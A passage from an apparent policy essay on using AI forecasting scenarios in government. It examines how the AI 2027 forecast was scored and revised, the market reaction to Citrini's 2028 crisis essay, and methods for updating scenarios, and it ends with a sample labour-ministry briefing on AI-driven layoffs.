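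Dammers and colleagues give four reasons for this. Many scenario studies contain no advice on how to use them, so officials come to see them as intellectual exercises. Ministries have to bargain with towns, companies and campaign groups, and find it easier to bargain over one clear picture. Politicians dislike unwelcome futures, and the Randstad planners believed the government would discourage investors by discussing low growth. Finally, some people want a particular answer, and analysts came under pressure to use only the scenarios with high traffic growth, which make a wider motorway look like better value.

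A labour minister could do any of this with the five UK worlds. If the government hopes for Augmented Growth, she may ask for a plan that suits it and ignore the others. A rule agreed beforehand would protect her better than a reminder in the meeting. Shell's rule was to test every significant investment proposal against its scenarios before deciding. Governments often have nobody who can impose such a rule on all the organisations involved, but a minister can impose it on her own officials. The complaint about missing advice is easier to address, because the briefer can add a sentence to each end state about what it would mean for the decision.

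The Dutch research covers environmental and planning policy, and it does not show that officials who used the whole set of scenarios made better decisions. The Netherlands has an unusually long tradition of scenario work, so officials in most other countries probably use scenarios no more carefully than Dutch officials do.

### How people read *AI 2027*

Readers of an event sequence have only one story to remember, and they tend to remember its date. *AI 2027* found a large audience. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended it on the AI Futures Project website because such work can help people notice important questions. Lifland told AXRP that it got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best 10% of cases, and that most of the response was positive. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September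 2026, but that does not show that any senator changed a decision.

Lifland was pleased that many readers came to believe AI could change the world quickly. He was disappointed that so few responded with good sequences of their own, and he had not expected the title to draw so much attention to a single year. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast. Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal found mistakes in the timelines forecast. The team corrected its model where it agreed with them, but Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that such work has little value.

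The title did hide a wide spread of dates. According to the team's later note, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already 2028 when the story came out, and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task. The team had said some of this at launch, but far more people saw the title than read the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The post gave Kokotajlo's modal and median years and called the story an "80th percentile" fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

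In December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that the team had retreated. *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a new median. Several also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's assumptions and labeled as such.

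These mistakes make the change look much larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Someone who compared the 2027 of the title with Lifland's new median would see a delay of eight years. The journalists were right that both men now expected AGI later. The team also conceded that it had not published its new modal dates or its old medians prominently, and it changed the website to use Kokotajlo's assumptions, since he was the one people quoted.

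A ministry can avoid most of this by giving the same statistic, from the same person or group, in every version of a briefing. It can also put the range in the title, as in "Large AI layoffs: 20 to 40 per cent by 2030" rather than "Layoffs 2029", because a briefing for a minister does not need a title that attracts readers.

### Measuring events against the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their story against events. In their method, forecasters write a detailed story, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or have taken a different course entirely. If events are on track, the forecasters estimate how fast things are moving compared with the story and shift the remaining dates to match.

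They expressed the speed as a multiplier. At 1, events are keeping pace with the story, and at 0.5 they are moving half as fast. Overall, the measures with numbers attached were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of the descriptions without numbers had come true on time. Some examples show how uneven the result was:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
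| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that is no longer a useful test, was 72 per cent when the forecast began. It rose by 2.5 points, while the team had expected 13. Annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, was slightly higher than in the scenario.

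The 65 per cent figure depends on how the team combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The team thought this gave one subject too much weight, so it averaged within each category first. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. The team's choice is reasonable, but a briefer who quotes the 65 per cent figure should also quote the median.

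The score also depends on an accurate record of the original prediction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. On this measure, AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the team's 2025 model that reached the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

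The oddest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which the team put at 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A May 2026 post on the AI blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, which was therefore doing much worse than 65 per cent suggested. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had changed their minds about the starting point. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes research 30 per cent faster today and expects 60 per cent in a year. He later decides that the first figure should have been 10 per cent, and after a year he measures 35 per cent. The speedup has risen by only 5 of the expected 30 points, or 17 per cent, if he counts from his original figure, but by 25 points, or 83 per cent, if he counts from the corrected one.

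The critic accepted the explanation and corrected his post. He still had a point, because the speed-up of research drives everything that happens in the story after 2026, and nobody can observe it directly. Kokotajlo's answer also shows that AI had sped up research less by the end of 2025 than the team had predicted.

### From a pace to new dates

In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of that pace, 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the surge would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

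The method assumes that the past pace will continue, which is a strong assumption in a story where AI speeds up its own development. If that feedback is stronger than the team thought, an average over 2025 makes the later dates too late. If it is weaker, the surge may not come, in which case dividing by 0.65 gives a date for something that will not happen. The calculation is therefore most reliable for the next few steps in a sequence.

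Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, and their medians moved both ways. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, they brought their dates forward. The length of task that AI could manage was growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Programming agents had also become much more useful and popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Their medians for AGI were then as follows:

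| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Within a year the dates had moved later by two to four years and then earlier by about eighteen months. Forecasts should move when the evidence changes, so these revisions alone don't make them worthless. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, so the changes since 2025 are small by comparison. For a minister, the gap between the two men's forecasts may matter more than either man's revisions, because they work together and share a model but still differ by several years.

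In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) scored the story again and found events moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. By the same arithmetic as before, the surge would begin between March and October 2027. The team had removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may account for some of the rise from 65 per cent.

The story was furthest off on public concern. In it, more and more Americans see AI as an important problem, but the survey the team had chosen showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues felt that people were talking about AI much more, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. The survey is probably the better guide, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Public concern also has little to do with how fast AI improves, so it should be scored separately.

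The story's forecast for China also seems to have been wrong. In the story, the Chinese government has begun merging its AI companies' research and sending most new chips to a single site by mid-2026. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. By one measure, Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, compared with six months in the story. American companies' security was also behind the story's forecast. OpenBrain can resist well-organised criminals by mid-2026, but the team doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could yet resist AI agents.

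The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. This assumption is easy to lose in a summary, and the team had not been clear about it before. A minister who is considering a slowdown should read the dates as forecasts of what happens without one.

### What outsiders found

Others have compared the story with events using looser methods. In autumn 2025 one blogger concluded, in *Checking in on AI-2027*, that reality was about a month behind the story, because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. August ended five months after the story was published, so a one-month delay means that events were moving at about 83 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event due in March 2027 would come late that summer.

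FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the original timelines forecast and gave the latest median of anyone involved for the superhuman coder, 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of its forecasters listed events that resembled the story. Anthropic's Mythos model had become a powerful hacker as a side effect of getting better at programming, as OpenBrain's Agent-1 does, and Anthropic had kept it from the public. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic, then blacklisted the company after a dispute over limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. China, however, had played almost no visible part. The forecaster moved his median from 2032 to 2031.

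That is a small change for such a long list of matches, and he was right to be careful. He admitted he had no way to measure how many details the story got right, and some of the matches are loose. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who worry about safety, whereas in reality the government blacklisted an entire company. FutureSearch also places the story's passage on Pentagon contracts in early 2026, but the passage is set in late 2026, more than a year after Anthropic's real contract. Dates are the easiest part of an event sequence to check, but someone looking for resemblances can easily overlook them.

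Epoch AI, a research institute, worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to score 421 people's forecasts of the events of 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On average they predicted AI test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. They expected 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was about 81. On a cybersecurity test they expected 62 per cent, and the result was 82.

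They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

People who expected very capable machines before 2030 forecast 2025 test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Accurate forecasts of those scores are therefore weak evidence about who is right about 2027 and after. Accuracy in the early chapters of *AI 2027*, which mostly extend existing trends, would also be weak evidence about that later period.

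In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared a wide range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public were the most wrong, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd was more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent in September.

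Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. In the story, the largest AI company has an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But his figure for the overall pace, 70 to 90 per cent, comes from the *AI 2027* team, so his verdict is only partly independent. He also notes that AI had not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment, as most forecasters had predicted. A labour ministry needs to know this as much as the test scores.

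### Ahead of the story in November 2026

The team published its largest change yet on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The team calculated from this that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

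All the update's authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50 per cent. The authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent.

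They checked the date in several ways. Extending recent trends in various measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. These checks are not independent, since several rest on Anthropic's own reports of how much its staff use AI or on METR's estimate for that one company. METR also said that a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. At 1.3 times, the world would probably be behind the story.

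The team wrote the update in a hurry, warned that it might contain errors, and could not settle on why its model had been wrong. It also called for a pause in AI development in the same post. A briefer can still pass on such a forecast, but should check the reasoning and mention that the forecasters are campaigning for a policy. The briefer should also pass on the figure of 4 per cent, because a minister who knows that the best available model gave little warning of this change can better judge how much to rely on the next date it produces.

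The story is close to reality on some subjects and far from it on others. Revenue and the speed of AI research are ahead of the story, but China's merger of its AI companies and the rise in public concern had not appeared by August. A single multiplier would average these differences, although a minister might need them separately. Faster research brings her deadlines forward, while the absence of a Chinese national project removes one of the main reasons for haste in the story's later chapters.

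### Replacing a set of end states

Nobody can score a set of end states this way, because it offers so little to check before its target year. At least four of the five UK worlds will turn out wrong, because the country can end up in only one. Revising a set means writing new end states, as the UK team did in 2026.

van den Berg, Scholten and colleagues (2021), in *Updating scenarios*, looked for an established way of doing this and found none, although planners have used scenarios for about fifty years. Shell advised writing new scenarios when the assumptions behind the old ones had changed, but did not explain how to fit new information into existing ones. The International Energy Agency revises its scenarios every year and decides case by case which proposed policies to include. In 1992 climate researchers updated their emissions scenarios of 1990 by adjusting two of them and adding four.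 They described the new information in detail but did not explain why some of it called for an adjustment and some for a new scenario.

van den Berg and colleagues propose dividing each scenario into four layers. At the top is the framework, meaning the uncertainties that separate the scenarios from one another. Below it come the storylines, then the basic facts about the industry, then the numbers. The planner judges how much a development matters and how uncertain it is, and uses this to decide which layer has to change. Applied to the labour ministry, a fall in the price of AI agents might change only the numbers. A law requiring a person to approve an AI system's decisions would change the storyline of Transformation Economy. If AI systems began to own and run companies, the ministry might need a new uncertainty and therefore a new set.

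The researchers tried their method on three scenarios for the European electricity market, asking how the spread of electric cars should change them. They found the method made the update more orderly and easier to explain. Because they ran the trial themselves, it gives little idea of how well the method would work for others.

When a team replaces its set of scenarios, readers stop looking at the old one, and nobody has to say how well it did. Scoring avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project's mistakes are easy to find because it published dates and then graded them. A team that writes end states can come closer to this by attaching short-term questions to each scenario, such as the ministry's question about redundancies. It can also publish a note with each new set that lists which assumptions failed and when the team noticed.

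### A story about 2028 that frightened investors

A briefer also has to consider who else might read the account. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an event sequence written with Alap Shah and narrated as if from June 2028. In the essay, according to Digital Today, AI agents replace office workers on a large scale, those workers spend less, loans to software companies go bad and a recession follows. The introduction called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

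On Monday the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell by 1 per cent. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6 per cent. Other companies named in the essay, including Uber, Mastercard and Visa, fell by 4 per cent or more. IBM fell the most, by 13 per cent, its largest one-day fall since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the market's fall that week "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

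The essay was only part of the explanation. Investors were also worried about tariffs, and The Edge Singapore linked IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Code could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. At about the same time, the writer Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Selling of this kind had begun before the essay appeared. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent on 12 February as investors sold companies they expected AI to hurt.

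The best evidence that the essay had an effect is that shares in the companies it named fell several times as far as the market. This is uncertain, because reporters may have listed the named companies that fell furthest, and because Citrini chose companies that already looked vulnerable. The fear already existed, and the essay probably influenced which shares people sold that Monday, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

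By Thursday Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal accusing people who believed the essay of ignoring basic economics (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). So the essay did start an argument about its own steps, which is one purpose of an event sequence, but only after investors had sold.

Citrini's essay opened with a clear disclaimer but still became part of the week's financial news. A ministry's sequence of events could have a larger effect, because readers would assume that officials knew something the public didn't. The ministry can leave out the names of real companies, which its decision rarely needs, and write each page on the assumption that a newspaper will print it without the others.

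### A one-page briefing

The sample briefing below is for the labour minister and uses the ministry's invented figures. It has three end states, compared with five in the UK set, and defines them broadly enough to cover every outcome. This allows them to have honest probabilities, which a detailed world like Slow Burn cannot have. Each end state comes with a single dated path, so that the minister can see how it might happen and her officials can later check the dates. The briefing begins with the decision because the Dutch officials complained of scenarios that left them wondering what to do.

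> **Payments for people who lose their jobs to AI: December 2026**
>
> We ask you to approve £20 million for 2027 to write the rules for these payments, pass the law and work out how to identify the people who need them. The complete system would cost £100 million and prevent about £500 million of harm if large layoffs came, so it is worth building if their chance is above 20 per cent. We put the chance by the end of 2030, by any route, at 20 to 40 per cent.
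>
> The country could be in one of three situations in December 2030. We give one of many possible paths to each, and we expect events to differ from it.
>
> *Little Change.* Few firms trust AI with whole tasks, and unemployment is normal. On one path, expensive mistakes in 2027 worry insurers, a court in 2028 makes firms liable for what their AI agents do, and most firms drop the agents in 2029. Hardly anyone would claim the payments.
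>
> *Supervised Work.* Most firms use AI, and people check what it does. On one path, prices fall in 2027, a law in 2028 requires a qualified person to approve important work, and colleges are training those people by 2029. A few thousand people a year would claim.
>
> *Large Layoffs.* Firms have replaced whole departments. On one path, an insurer closes its claims office in early 2028 and its rivals follow that autumn. Unemployment reaches 6.2 per cent in April 2029 and 7 per cent in December. If we had prepared nothing by then, the first payments would be two years away.
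>
> We have agreed in advance what we will conclude from four signposts:
>
> 1. If large employers blame AI for 100,000 redundancies within a year, we will put the chance of Large Layoffs above one half.
> 2. If firms with our adoption grants cut jobs faster than similar firms without them, we will conclude that AI is replacing staff and that Supervised Work is less likely.
> 3. If more than half of firms use AI at the end of 2028, and there are as many entry-level vacancies as today, we will conclude that Supervised Work is arriving.
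> 4. If fewer than a quarter of firms use AI at the end of 2028, we will conclude that Little Change is arriving.
>
> We propose one trigger. When unemployment reaches 6.2 per cent, the head of the employment service will hire and train the payment staff without asking you again. This takes eight months. In the fastest rise we are planning for, unemployment would reach 7 per cent in that time, which is when people will need the payments. We would not hire sooner, because the staff would have nothing to do.
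>
> In June we told you that 20 per cent of firms would be using AI by now. The figure is 26 per cent, so we have brought forward the first step of the Supervised Work and Large Layoffs paths by three months. We will check all the dates again in June 2027 and tell you which were wrong. The security ministry will brief you separately on the danger of people losing control of AI systems.
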